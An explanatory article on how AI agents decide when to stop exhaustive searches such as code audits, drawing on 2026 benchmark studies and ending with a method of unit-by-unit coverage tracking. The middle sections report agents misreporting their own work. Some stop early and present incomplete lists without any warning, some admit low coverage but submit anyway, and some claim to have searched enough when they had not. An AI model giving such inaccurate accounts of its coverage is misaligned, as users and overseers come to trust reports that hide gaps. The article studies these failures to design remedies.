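# When to Stop an Open-Ended Search: Stopping Rules for Agents Doing Audits and Sweeps

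## What an open-ended task is and what a stopping rule has to settle

A stopping rule is a condition, chosen before a search begins, that ends the search. Anyone looking for an unknown number of things needs one, such as a software tester hunting for bugs, an ecologist listing the species in a forest, or a lawyer going through a company's email before a trial. AI agents now need one too, when people ask them to audit a code repository or find every court opinion that cites a certain case. A sweep is a task that asks for every instance of something in a body of material.

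An agent told to "make this test pass" edits the code, runs the test, and is finished when the test passes. An agent told to "find every unsafe call" (every call that passes unchecked input to a function that can do damage with it) has no such endpoint. Whether it has reported ten calls or fifty, nothing in the repository changes when it reports the last one.

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. The harness is the program that runs the loop, supplies the tools and can end the run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the user's request to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, such as a command to list files, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If the model writes a message to the user instead, the turn ends.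 Without a further rule, a sweep therefore ends when the model writes its report.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide from the team behind the coding agent Claude Code, gives the same default of stopping when the model judges the task complete or needs more information. The guide also describes a stricter arrangement, in which the user states a goal and a second model checks whether it has been met each time the agent tries to stop. If it hasn't, the agent goes back to work unless it has run out of turns. Anthropic recommends this for tasks with "verifiable exit criteria", such as a target score for a web page. A user could set the goal "every unsafe call is on the list", but the second model would need a complete list of unsafe calls to check it. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code says that without a check the agent can run, "looks done" is the only signal that the work is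 finished. Agents that rely on that signal often stop early.

### Passes, findings, recall and precision

A pass is one complete attempt by an agent at the sweep or an assigned part of it. A finding is one distinct item that the agent reports, with duplicates merged. It may be true or false.

Merging findings takes some care. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) had agents audit packages that let Rust programs use libraries written in C. They counted defects by root cause, treating everything that one coherent fix removes as a single defect. One of their audits had split a single root cause into ten findings, so counting reports would have counted the same defect ten times.

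Recall is the share of all true instances that the search found. Precision is the share of reported findings that are true instances. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, a set of 900 research questions for web-searching agents, write them as

precision = |S ∩ G| / |S|, recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|

where S is the set of answers the agent submits and G is the set of correct answers. Suppose a repository holds 50 unsafe calls and an agent reports 40, of which 36 are real. Precision is 36/40, or 90%. Recall is 36/50, or 72%, and 14 calls remain. Anyone can work out the precision by inspecting the 40 reports. Recall depends on the 50, and outside a benchmark nobody has that number.

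### Three quantities behind "are we done?"

The question "are we done?" combines three separate questions: how many true instances the search has not found, how likely more work is to turn up something new, and whether that find would be worth the work.

They can conflict. Suppose that one more pass over either of two invented repositories costs $50. In repository A, 200 instances remain, each a security hole that the owner would pay $10,000 to know about, but a pass has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching any given one. In repository B, 2 instances remain, both misspelt comments worth $1 apiece, and a pass has an even chance of catching each. If m instances remain and a pass catches each independently with probability p, the chance of at least one new find is 1 − (1 − p)^m, and the expected number of finds is mp.

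| | Repository A | Repository B |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining number | 200 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one new find | 18% | 75% |
| Expected number of new finds | 0.2 | 1 |
| Expected value of the pass | $2,000 | $1 |
| Cost of the pass | $50 | $50 |

A is far from done and B is nearly done by the number remaining, but B deserves another pass by the chance of a new find. The value of the finds favors A only because the security holes in A are valued more highly than the misspellings in B. If the two were swapped, this measure would favor B, while the top three rows would stay the same.

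Something close to repository B exists in practice, with a much larger pool. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had agents audit 20 open-source repositories and compared the reports with the bugs that maintainers went on to fix. Human and AI graders judged about 85% of the agents' findings to be real bugs. The researchers estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of those real bugs would stay unfixed for at least a decade. When they ran the same agent repeatedly, the results fitted a statistical model with a stable core of findings that most runs report and an infinite pool of rare ones. If that model is right, another pass will nearly always find something new, and there is no useful answer to how many findings are left. The new find may or may not be worth having. As Paina and colleagues point out, an unfixed bug is not necessarily trivial, since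 maintainers may not know of it or may lack the time to fix it.

Which of the three matters most depends on what the sweep is for. A lawyer who has to certify that a search was complete needs to know how many items remain unfound. A maintainer with a fixed budget cares more about what the next $50 will buy.

### Stopping early and running on

A stopping rule can fail by ending the search while finds worth the effort are still within reach, or by letting it go on after they have run out. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents are aware of their budgets, calls these errors "false abort" and "false continue". Every run in that study eventually succeeds or fails, so the researchers could count both errors afterwards. A sweep doesn't end in a clear success or failure, since a report that lists 36 of 50 unsafe calls looks just like a complete report on a repository that has 36.

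An agent that searches for too long wastes money, even though this looks safer than stopping too early. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that unnecessary searching can also make a model's answers worse, and in particular makes the model less able to decline a question that has no answer. Gupta and colleagues saw the same problem with lists, where some agents found every correct item and then kept adding wrong ones.

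Repeated audits also produce more false findings. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave AI auditors 110 short Python programs that failed a hidden set of tests and 150 that passed it. One of the auditors flagged 10.7% of the defective programs in a single reading. Over eight readings, it flagged 30.0% of them, but also 16.0% of the programs that passed. Acting on a false finding can break correct code. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, used agents to write and audit new versions of ten standard Linux tools. In one round on the text-search tool grep, the auditing agent misread the manual and reported correct behavior as a fault. The coding agent changed that behavior, and the change had to be undone in the next audit.

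It is less clear how readily agents invent findings once the real ones run out. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. But when Momeu and Sen ran six audits on a Rust package in which earlier audits had found little, and asked each for 25 new defects, each filed only one or two findings. An AI judge rated none of them false. The agents may have held back because they were also told to back every finding with evidence, and six audits of one package is a small sample. The three audits with a commercial model still cost between $18 and $27 each, and the three with an open model cost about $2 or less each.

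### Why empty results do not settle it

An obvious rule, stopping after two or three passes in a row that find nothing new, does not distinguish between a search with nothing left to find and one where the agent cannot see what is left. Running the same agent again with the same prompt is a poor way to tell which is the case.

In Dong's experiment, one auditor's eighth reading added only 0.23 percentage points of recall, but Dong does not take this as a sign that there was nothing more to catch. Dong's software ran that model at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from its output, so the later readings were close to copies of the first. The model's verdict varied between readings on only 3 of the 110 defective programs, all of which had failed hidden tests. A stronger model from the same company flagged only 4 of the 110 in eight readings, partly because a flag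 required a finding that the model graded as serious enough to block the code. When Dong counted findings of any severity, the same model covered 59.1% of the defective programs, along with 34.0% of the ones that passed.

Sometimes an agent reports no problems of a certain kind because it isn't looking for them. In the main experiment by Momeu and Sen, no audit without specific instructions reported unnecessary use of Rust's "unsafe" code, which the compiler does not check. A person reading those audits might have concluded that the package had no unnecessary unsafe code. The researchers then ran one audit with instructions that named the problem, and it produced 28 findings. The judge rated none of them false, though it considered nine trivial.

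Shafique and colleagues had an auditing agent compare each Linux tool with its manual and either accept it or send it back. In grep, a missing option got through four audit rounds before a later round caught it. In less, a program for paging through text, eleven options that the program read but never acted on also got through four rounds. The hardest case was make, which builds software from source code. After passing its own tests and more than 20 audit rounds, it could still build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this through a different kind of search, using make to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages. The repairs took about another week.

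### Closed and open collections

Some sweeps cover a closed collection, where someone could read every item and decide whether it belongs on the list. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) defines exhaustive search as a task in which an agent is given a question and a fixed set of N documents, and must return every document that answers the question. Its ten collections range from about 4,700 documents to 291,000, with labels that show which ones belong. An agent can work through such a collection to the end, and its user can check that it did.

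An agent can read every document and still miss some of what it is looking for. Zhang and colleagues built a simple agent that had a cheap model classify every document in turn, and its recall was 80.8%.

An open collection has no full list to work through. The bugs in a program are the standard example, since one file can hold any number of them. Paina and colleagues measured recall against 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over 18 months, knowing that this was only part of the total. Momeu and Sen counted the distinct defects that nobody had yet reported publicly, instead of computing recall. It can also be unclear whether something belongs in an open collection. Three of Dong's auditor families between them never flagged 57 of the defective programs, and two AI raters judged that in 44 of these the written specification did not settle what the program should have done.

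The web is open too, for practical purposes. An agent searching it has to distinguish between not having found a thing yet and the thing not existing, which Gupta and colleagues call "absence of evidence" and "evidence of absence".

Searching a repository can be a closed or an open-ended task, depending on the request. Finding every call to a function is closed, because a text search will usually list the calls, while finding every bug is open-ended. Finding every unsafe call is in between, because the files and calls are finite and an agent could read them all, but someone has to judge whether each call is unsafe.

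### An invented audit

One example will serve for comparing the methods. It is invented, and so are all its figures. An agent sweeps a repository of 400 files for unsafe calls. It makes five passes with the same instructions, and starts each one afresh, without access to the earlier reports. With duplicates merged, the results are these:

| Pass | Findings reported | New findings | Distinct findings so far |
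|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 2 | 30 | 12 | 43 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 51 |
| 4 | 31 | 5 | 56 |
| 5 | 32 | 4 | 60 |

The first two passes have 18 findings in common. Across all five, some findings come up every time and others only once:

| Number of passes that reported the finding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of findings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The 20 findings in the first column are singletons, meaning that exactly one pass reported each one. Nobody has yet checked any of the 60, so some may be false.

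Real audits can be like this. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten runs of the same agent scan on one version of Pillow, an image-processing library for Python. Each run reported 125 to 147 findings, but not the same ones. On average, a second run added 32 findings to the first, a third added 18, and later runs added fewer.

The owner of the invented repository could use the two tables to argue for stopping or for continuing. New findings have dropped from 31 to 4 per pass, so there seems to be little left to find. But a third of the findings came up in only one of the five passes, so a single pass evidently misses a lot, and all five together may have missed some as well. Standard methods can turn each observation into an estimate, and on this audit the estimates disagree.

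## How agents stop when the choice is left to them

The answer keys in *MExAS* let Zhang and colleagues measure how much agents miss when they decide for themselves that a sweep is over.

The ten tasks come from fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. In the largest, the agent searches 290,956 pairs of statement and passage for every statement that its passage contradicts. In others, it looks for every program that an online judge rejected, every contract clause of a certain kind, or every clinical note that contains a medical error. The documents an agent should return, called targets, make up 3.7% to 8.4% of a collection.

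Zhang and colleagues tested three agents: OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra, both in the Codex harness, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. The agents could search files and write and run programs, but had no internet access. The researchers prompted them to find every matching document and mentioned no budget. Each agent ran ten times per task, using a different random half of the collection each time, for 100 runs per agent.

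| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tokens processed / tokens in collection | Cost of one run on all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | 56.4% | 0.06 | $36 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | 61.0% | 0.08 | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | 64.4% | 2.56 | $317 |
| GPT-6-Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | 54.5% | 1.61 | $29 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either is low. Models process text in word fragments called tokens.

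The last row is the simple baseline. Its harness gave GPT-6-Luna, a much weaker model, batches of up to 20 documents until none were left, so the model did not decide when to stop. The baseline came within about a point of Opus's recall for less than a tenth of the cost, and it had higher recall than both Codex agents while costing less than either. It also returned many more wrong documents. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a stronger agent check its output, which would still cost far less than running Opus on everything. They ran the baseline only once per task, so a one-point difference in recall means little.

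The precision figures are probably too low for all four. When an AI judge reviewed 1,000 of the three agents' false positives, it attributed 58.5% of them to mistakes in the answer key.

### Larger collections, less reading

Zhang and colleagues also varied the size of the collections and ran each agent three times at each size. As the samples grew from 10% of a collection to all of it, average recall fell from 80.0% to 48.4% for GPT-6.1-Sol and from 84.3% to 53.1% for GPT-6-Astra. For Opus, it fell only slightly, from 84.2% to 81.2%.

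The Codex agents did not read more when given a larger collection. The researchers measured reading by searching the agent's tool output for each document's distinctive five-word sequences. In one GPT-6.1-Sol run on the full set of contradictions, 98.9% of the documents never appeared in that output. The agent saw most of the text of 4,510 documents when given a quarter of that collection, but of only 1,338 when given all of it.

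Token counts follow the same pattern. GPT-6.1-Sol took in 0.30 million new input tokens on the half-size sets of clinical notes, which hold about 0.28 million tokens. It took in 0.27 million on the half-size sets of contradictions, which hold 7.76 million.

### Written rules and sub-agents

The Codex agents mostly wrote programs to filter the documents instead of reading them. On the contradictions, GPT-6.1-Sol printed 295 documents and wrote rules that looked for clashing negations, numbers, actions and dates. It applied the rules to the whole collection, inspected samples of the matches, adjusted the rules and returned 3,260 documents. Of these, 2,057 were correct, including 1,523 that the rules found without the model ever seeing their text. But recall was only 18%.

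The agents missed errors that their filtering rules could not detect. GPT-6-Astra, looking for claims that the evidence refuted, filtered out claims whose words all appeared in the evidence. One of those claims swapped two reviewers' ratings, but the agent treated it as correct because both numbers appeared in the evidence. In the programming task, GPT-6.1-Sol ran each program on the sample tests in the problem statement and investigated the failures. Of the 305 rejected programs, 221 pass every sample test and fail only on the judge's hidden tests, and the agent missed 197 of those 221.

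Opus used sub-agents in 99 of its 100 runs, with a median of 56.5 per run. Sub-agents are separate model runs that an agent starts to do part of the work. To save money, the researchers restricted them to a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. On the full set of contradictions, Opus split the documents into 179 parts and had a sub-agent label every document in each, which gave 80% recall. On the programs, its sub-agents compared the code with the problem statement and found 214 of the 221 faulty programs that pass the sample tests. They also flagged many good programs, and the judge had accepted 207 of the 501 that Opus returned. On three other tasks Opus, too, narrowed the text with keyword rules before its sub-agents read any of it.

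Combining the sub-agents' work also introduced errors. The sub-agents marked 5,161 documents as possible contradictions. Opus checked 30 of these, judged about 23 to be real and kept all 5,161. According to the answer key, only 26.4% were real. Keeping them raised recall from 68.0% to 79.7% but lowered precision from 67.5% to 54.9%. Mistakes in the key may explain part of the gap between Opus's estimate and the key's figure, but Opus had also graded its own sample.

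### Failing to search and failing to recognize

An agent can miss a target by never looking at the document or by misjudging it. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues gave each agent 100 documents per task, half of them targets. Average F1 was 92.9% for both Codex agents and 94.0% for Opus, and recall was about 93% for all three. So the agents could recognize most targets in a small set, and the Codex agents' much lower recall on the full task came largely from targets they never looked at.

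The test is less informative about precision, because the small sets contain so many targets. An agent that finds 93% of targets and wrongly flags 7% of other documents has a precision of 93% when half the documents are targets. With the same error rates, its precision is about 41% when only 5% are targets. So a drop in precision on the full collections doesn't necessarily mean that the agents judged documents less accurately.

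The reading data support the same conclusion for the Codex agents. In three of the tasks, 84% to 98% of the targets they missed had never appeared in their tool output. When most of a target's text did appear, the agents returned that target 91% of the time.

Opus failed differently. In its run on the full set of contradictions, it missed 2,359 targets, but its sub-agents had seen most of the text of 2,345 of them, so nearly all the misses were errors of judgment by the smaller model. In another task, which asks for court passages that attach the wrong summary to a cited case, the sub-agents saw most of the text of 81% of the documents, but recall was only 34%, compared with 80% in the small test. The rule "stop when every document has been read" would have let the run on contradictions stop with a fifth of the targets still missing.

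### What the agents reported at the end

Zhang and colleagues checked the final message of all 300 runs on half-size collections for any acknowledgment that the search might be incomplete.

| | Acknowledged possible incompleteness | Mentioned only a limitation of the method | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72 | 27 | 1 |

In 184 of the 200 Codex runs, the user got a list with no warning. The agent that missed the least gave the most warnings, so the absence of a warning is no evidence that a search was complete.

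Of the 16 Codex warnings, 14 came from the 20 runs on the contradictions, the largest collection, and two came from the 20 runs on refuted claims. One of the 14 stated that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed". The 160 runs on the other eight tasks produced no warnings. Those tasks include the court passages, where the Codex agents also left most of the collection unread.

An agent can be justifiably confident about each document it leaves out and still have low recall. In its run on the full set of programs, GPT-6.1-Sol gave a confidence of 0.94 to its verdict on programs it had excluded after they passed the sample tests. That confidence was justified, since the judge had accepted about 95% of the programs that passed those tests. But the other 5% included most of the rejected programs the agent was supposed to find.

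### Early stopping in shopping and research

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shop on simulated websites. Among the products that meet the user's requirements, the agent must buy the one that best fits the user's preferences. In the hardest version, a search returns 2,112 products on 88 pages, and the best one is never on the first page. GPT-5.6-Sol, with a high reasoning setting, bought the best product in 90% of runs when the site was neutral. In another test, the site promoted other products with sponsored slots, favorable rankings, badges and similar devices, though all the facts stayed accurate and the sorting and filtering tools still worked. In all 50 of these runs, the agent stopped on the first page with a product that met the requirements but was not the best.

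The agents could take up to 250 steps per run, and no run in the study reached that limit, so the agents chose to stop. The neutral runs show that this agent was able to search further. The researchers reviewed 200 runs from across the study and found that agents often said they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the best product.

Instructions to search broadly and verify before buying raised the success rate only from 0% to 13.3%. A modified harness raised it to 80.0%. This harness had the agent write down the user's objective before browsing and gave it a tool in which it had to justify, with evidence from the site, why its search was complete enough. The success rate was 66.7% with the tool alone and 6.7% with the written objective alone. These figures come from three runs of each of five tasks.

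A shopper needs only one product and can stop at an acceptable one, but an agent sweeping a repository has no equivalent reason to stop. The site was also designed to make the first page attractive. The figure of 50 out of 50 therefore doesn't indicate how often sweeps end early. It does show that an agent able to search a large collection may not do so if the first results look good enough.

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, studied agents answering research questions on the web. They chose 215 questions whose answers must satisfy at least three independent conditions. A separate model followed each run and recorded, for each candidate answer, which conditions it met according to the search results and which the agent believed it met. They call it "illusory completion" when an agent treats a question as solved although some condition is unchecked or violated.

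The most accurate agent tested without added help, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly. In 52.1% of cases, it gave an answer when at least one of the question's conditions lacked supporting evidence. Some of those answers were still correct, so scoring only the final answers would not reveal the missing support. In about a third of cases, the agent stopped with at least one condition unaddressed. Its runs averaged 48 turns out of a limit of 100, so it generally had room to continue.

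The researchers then compared two remedies on an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI:

| | Accuracy | Average turns | Distinct candidates per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 39.1% | 43.8 | 0.24 |
| Forced to take extra search turns | 41.3% | 70.5 | 0.10 |
| Shown a running record of unchecked conditions | 50.7% | 41.6 | 0.29 |

The extra turns helped the agent verify answers it already had, but it considered few new ones. With the record, it was more accurate and used fewer turns. The test used questions with a few conditions and a single answer, not sweeps. Still, a harness can list which files in a repository the agent has checked, just as it can with conditions.

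*DeepSearchQA* is closer to a sweep in form, because many of its questions ask for a complete list. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent scored highest in the original tests, answering 66.1% of questions exactly right and 10.0% entirely wrong. The rest were split fairly evenly between answers that had every correct item plus something wrong (10.3%) and answers that had only some of the correct items (about 14%).

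Gupta and colleagues attribute the incomplete answers partly to stopping too early, but they scored only the answers and did not record how the agents searched. An agent that stopped early would get the same score as one that searched for hours without success. In one case, the reason for the incomplete answer is clear. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold all the data, reported that it could not open the file, and stopped. The Gemini agent found the same data, went on to other sources and got part of the answer. Both systems date from 2025, so the scores are out of date.

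### Several flaws in one file

Early stopping may also happen within a single document. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a model insert 1, 3, 5 or 9 security vulnerabilities into source files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens. They then asked Llama-3.3-70B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and GPT-4o-mini to list every type of vulnerability in each file. These models are all old by the standards of late 2026, and each answered a single prompt without tools.

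Recall generally fell as the number of vulnerabilities rose, while precision stayed near 100%. The researchers call this "count bias" and describe it as the model giving up after a few finds. Llama-3.3-70B, which they considered the best performer, had these results:

| Vulnerabilities in the file | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, C files | 94% | 62% | 54% | 46% |
| Average number found, C files | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
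| Recall, Python files | 51% | 40% | 51% | 59% |

The C results do not quite fit the description. The average number of flaws found keeps rising, whereas it would level off if the model gave up after a set number of finds. The model that inserted the flaws may have failed to add all nine when asked for nine, which would lower the measured recall even if the other models searched no differently. In Python, the trend was mostly reversed.

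A newer benchmark, *MultiVulnBench*, tests for the same problem. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues used 20,000 files, including some with no vulnerabilities. When a file had nine vulnerabilities, each of the five models got the complete list right in fewer than 10% of files in all four languages. This is not independent confirmation, because several of the researchers worked on both studies, and the JavaScript scores that *MultiVulnBench* highlights for Mistral's model match those in the 2025 paper. The researchers also warn that at some densities the files had too little variety in their vulnerability types, which inflated the scores. Neither study tested agents, which can return to a file several times, and it is unknown whether the effect persists in the frontier models of 2026.

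### Work that adds little

Agents also keep searching when there is little left to gain. The clearest case in *MExAS* is the search for clinical notes with medical errors. Opus processed 25.5 times as many tokens as the notes contained, at an average cost of $8.94 a run, and reached 96.7% recall. GPT-6.1-Sol reached 95.5% recall for $2.02, with higher precision than Opus (57.2% compared with 46.7%).

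In one run, Opus had 20 sub-agents review all 2,338 notes and told them that perhaps half contained an error. The true share was 3.8%. It then shuffled the notes and had 20 new sub-agents review them again, this time without an estimate of the error rate. Opus settled the disagreements between the two rounds itself, and ordered a third review of 393 notes that both rounds had passed but at least one had passed with low confidence. It added 17 notes to its answer from the disagreements and the third review, but 14 of them contained no error according to the answer key. The other 71 of the 85 false positives in the final answer were notes that both full rounds had flagged, so the second round had done little to remove false positives.

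The programming task cost even more, at $111 a run for Opus against $7 for GPT-6.1-Sol, but this time the more expensive agent had higher recall, at 95.6% against 65.1%. The amount of work an agent does is therefore not enough to show whether it has gone on too long.

*KARL* (2026), a study of search agents trained by reinforcement learning, describes an untrained comparison model that found a likely answer but kept verifying it until it had used all 200 steps, and never submitted an answer. The trained agent was more willing to answer on partial evidence, though in another case it quit after 13 queries without an answer. Ko and colleagues found that 40% of Tongyi DeepResearch's runs ended in what they call stagnation, meaning several search steps that settled nothing while a condition remained unchecked. Agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) kept querying sources they had judged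 useless.

### Why agents stop early

One possible reason is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The Codex agents did best on the two smallest collections, which are about the size of a context window, and their recall fell as collections grew. But an agent can get around the limit by working in batches, as Opus and the baseline did. GPT-6.1-Sol also took in three times as much new text on the programs as on the contradictions, so it had not reached its limit when it stopped reading the larger collection. A context limit also would not explain why an agent that can search 88 pages of products stops on the first. The limit helps explain why agents turn to filtering rules, but not why they accept the result.

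Agents may also be trying to save money, which would fit how little the Codex agents read. If so, they did it badly. GPT-6-Astra found less than the baseline that read everything and cost six times as much, partly because long agent runs are charged repeatedly for processing earlier text. No one told the agents in these experiments to save money, but training may have taught them to. Researchers could test this by stating different budgets for the same sweep and seeing whether the amount of reading changes.

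Training could also favor early stopping if it rewards a model for submitting an answer but not for searching thoroughly. The evidence is mixed. Tongyi DeepResearch, which was trained with reinforcement learning on long searches, left conditions unaddressed in 33% of cases, compared with 55% for an agent that ran on prompts alone. But it asserted without evidence that a condition held in 20% of cases, compared with 7% for the other agent. The two agents use different underlying models, so training may not have caused either difference. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) found that giving up or answering too early accounted for 75.1% and 85.4% of the failures of two small models that search images, and that the problem persisted after further training.

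Separating the effect of the model from that of the harness is equally hard. In *MExAS*, both OpenAI models ran in Codex and the Anthropic model ran in Claude Code, which has built-in support for sub-agents. Opus might have written filtering rules too if it had run in Codex. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 800 runs of agents doing scientific research and concluded that current agents fail to check and revise their results. It attributes this failure to the models because the failure recurred in all eight combinations of model and harness. But no model in the study ran in more than one harness, so the study could not directly compare the effects of model and harness.

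The remaining explanation, that agents judge their own coverage badly, has the best support because two experiments kept the model the same and changed what the agent had to work with. Ko and colleagues' agents gave better answers when they had a record of unchecked conditions, and the shopping agents stopped settling for the first page when a tool required evidence of a complete search. Simply getting the agent to do more work helped much less in both experiments.

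But poor judgment of coverage cannot be the whole explanation. In 14 of their 20 runs on the contradictions, the Codex agents acknowledged that they had not covered the collection but submitted their answers anyway. Nothing in the harness required them to continue.

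## Dividing the task into units that can be ticked off

A harness can refuse to end a run while part of the material is unread, but only if it has a list of the parts. Making that list turns some of an open-ended task into a finite one:

1. Write down the test for what counts as an instance, and decide the borderline cases in advance.
2. Choose the unit of work, such as a file, a function, a call or a document.
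3. List every unit with a program, not from the model's memory of what it has seen.
4. Give each unit a state: unread, read or unsure. Every unit starts as unread.
5. End this layer of the search only when no unit is unread.

A layer is one such list, worked through to the end. A sweep may need several, with different units.

The written test matters most when several agents share the work, because each would otherwise apply its own test. For unsafe calls, it would have to specify whether to count a call whose input comes from a configuration file that only an administrator can edit.

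Choosing a unit involves a trade-off. Files are easy to list, but an agent may report some of the instances in a file and miss the rest. If the unit is a single call, the agent can answer yes or no for each one, though the answer may depend on code elsewhere.

A layer can be finished while some of its units are still marked unsure, but a stronger model or a person must check those units, or the report must list them separately. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly skipped this step in *MExAS* when it kept every document its sub-agents were unsure about.

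### Replacing a deprecated function

Suppose an agent has to replace every use of `parse_date`, a deprecated Python function that still works but that its maintainers want everyone to stop using. Any code that could run the function counts as a use, but a comment that mentions it doesn't. Each unit to tick off is a place in the code that might use the function.

Three kinds of tool can list such places. A text search returns every line that contains the function's name. A syntax-tree query works on the parsed structure of the code, so it can match calls and ignore comments. A type checker, or the compiler in a compiled language, works out which definition each name refers to. If the maintainers mark the function as deprecated, the checker or compiler can report the uses it traces to that definition.

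| Place in the code | Text search | Syntax-tree query for calls by name | Type checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Call through an alias, in a file that imports `parse_date` as `pd` | Import line only | Missed | Listed |
| Function handed to other code as a value, without a call | Listed | Missed | Listed |
| Call whose function name the program assembles while running | Missed | Missed | Missed |
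| Generated code that the build writes | Missed if the tool skips build output | Missed if the tool skips build output | Listed if the build runs first |
| Code that the type checker's settings exclude | Listed | Listed | Missed |
| Comment that mentions the name | Listed wrongly | Not listed | Not listed |
| Unrelated function with the same name | Listed wrongly | Listed wrongly | Not listed |

The agent should combine the three lists and merge entries for the same place. A false candidate takes one reading to rule out, but the agent will never read a place that is missing from all three lists. If the combined list has 70 entries, the agent might finish with 52 uses to replace, 15 false candidates and 3 it is unsure about.

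None of the tools lists calls whose names the program assembles while running, so those calls need a separate layer. Python code often makes them through the built-in function `getattr`. A text search can list every use of `getattr`, and the agent can read each one to see whether it could look up `parse_date`.

After replacing everything, the agent can also check its work without relying on the lists by deleting the old function and running the build and the tests. Any remaining caller fails if the tests run it.

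### Deciding when a unit counts as read

An agent can open a file, skim it and mark it as read. To prevent this, the harness needs a definition of "read" that it can check.

*Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which each agent, before starting a step, writes sufficiency conditions that state what evidence would complete it. The agent then searches until it judges that it has met them. In one example, the conditions for collecting official projections of Japan's elderly population required the number of people aged 65 and over, their share of the population and the growth rate between decades, covering 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050. They also named three institutions whose figures the agent had to consult, and required it to note any discrepancies.

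The researchers tested the system on reports that prepare sales staff for meetings with ten customers. They scored each report from 1 to 5 on 124 questions. With the conditions, the average score was 4.31 and 82.1% of answers scored 4 or 5, compared with 4.02 and 73.7% without them. The agents also stopped sooner with the conditions, making 224 calls to public search tools instead of 327. The version with no outline of the questions to answer scored lowest, at 3.80 and 67.3%.

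Ten customers is a small sample, and the underlying model, GPT-4.1, is old. The agent also wrote its own conditions and judged whether it had met them. In a code sweep, the harness can do part of that checking. For example, if the agent must give a verdict and a reason for every call in the file that takes outside input, the harness can list those calls and confirm that each has a verdict, but not that the verdict is right.

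### Keeping the record outside the model

As a run gets longer, an agent can lose track of what it has done. In *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026) observed agents repeating searches and forgetting evidence they had already found. The paper suggests explicitly tracking how much of the material the agent has covered.

One study tested a simpler record of at most six items, made up of established facts and open questions. After each search, a separate model call updates the record, which the agent sees instead of its full history. The tests used GPT-4o-mini and covered four agent designs and three sets of questions. With the record written as free text, accuracy rose in 10 of the 12 combinations and fell slightly in two. The largest gain, from 14.4% to 25.9%, came on questions that require several facts in sequence.

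A fixed-field version of the record generally did worse, partly because the model filled the open questions with remarks such as "no evidence". This suggests letting the model write its notes freely while the harness tracks each unit's state. Six items could not hold a list of 400 files anyway, so the unit list belongs in a file or database.

Kausik and colleagues also had the harness end the search automatically when, for several rounds in a row, the agent's queries closely resembled recent ones and returned mostly text it had already seen. With one agent design on questions about code, this rule cut token use by 39% and raised accuracy by 16.2 points. Asking the model whether its search had stalled lowered accuracy by 3.3 or 5.0 points, depending on the prompt, and the more cautious prompt more than doubled token use. An agent can repeat itself before a sweep is complete, so when the rule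 triggers in a sweep, the harness should give the agent the next unread unit.

Coding agents have also benefited from an explicit record. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) tested such a record on 500 tasks that involved fixing known software problems. The harness showed the agent the current state of its work and intervened when the agent proposed a redundant action. The share of tasks solved rose from 56.2% to 64.2% with one model and from 75.8% to 81.0% with another, MiniMax M2.5, which also needed about a third fewer model calls. MiniMax solved 77.0% of tasks when the harness only showed the record and 80.4% when it only intervened. An agent may not make full use of a record it can see, so the harness may have to act on the record itself.

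The record for a sweep needs to include the unread units as well as the useful ones. The instructions in *Harness-1* (2026), a study of trained search agents, tell the agent to collect up to 30 documents and finish when that set is sufficient. That approach suits a question with one answer rather than a sweep.

### One session compared with many

The best test of dividing a code audit is *PROBE*. Paina and colleagues took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories as they stood on January 1, 2025, and used language models to search the next 18 months of changes (13,254 commits) for bug fixes. They kept only bugs that were already present on the starting date and merged duplicates, which left 2,457. They checked 100 of these by hand and rejected 12, so the reference set has some errors.

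The agents audited the January 2025 versions with no internet access and no revision history. An AI judge compared their findings with the reference bugs and counted a match if fixing either one would also fix the other. In each of five trials, the judge recognized 65 or 66 of the 67 matches that experts had confirmed.

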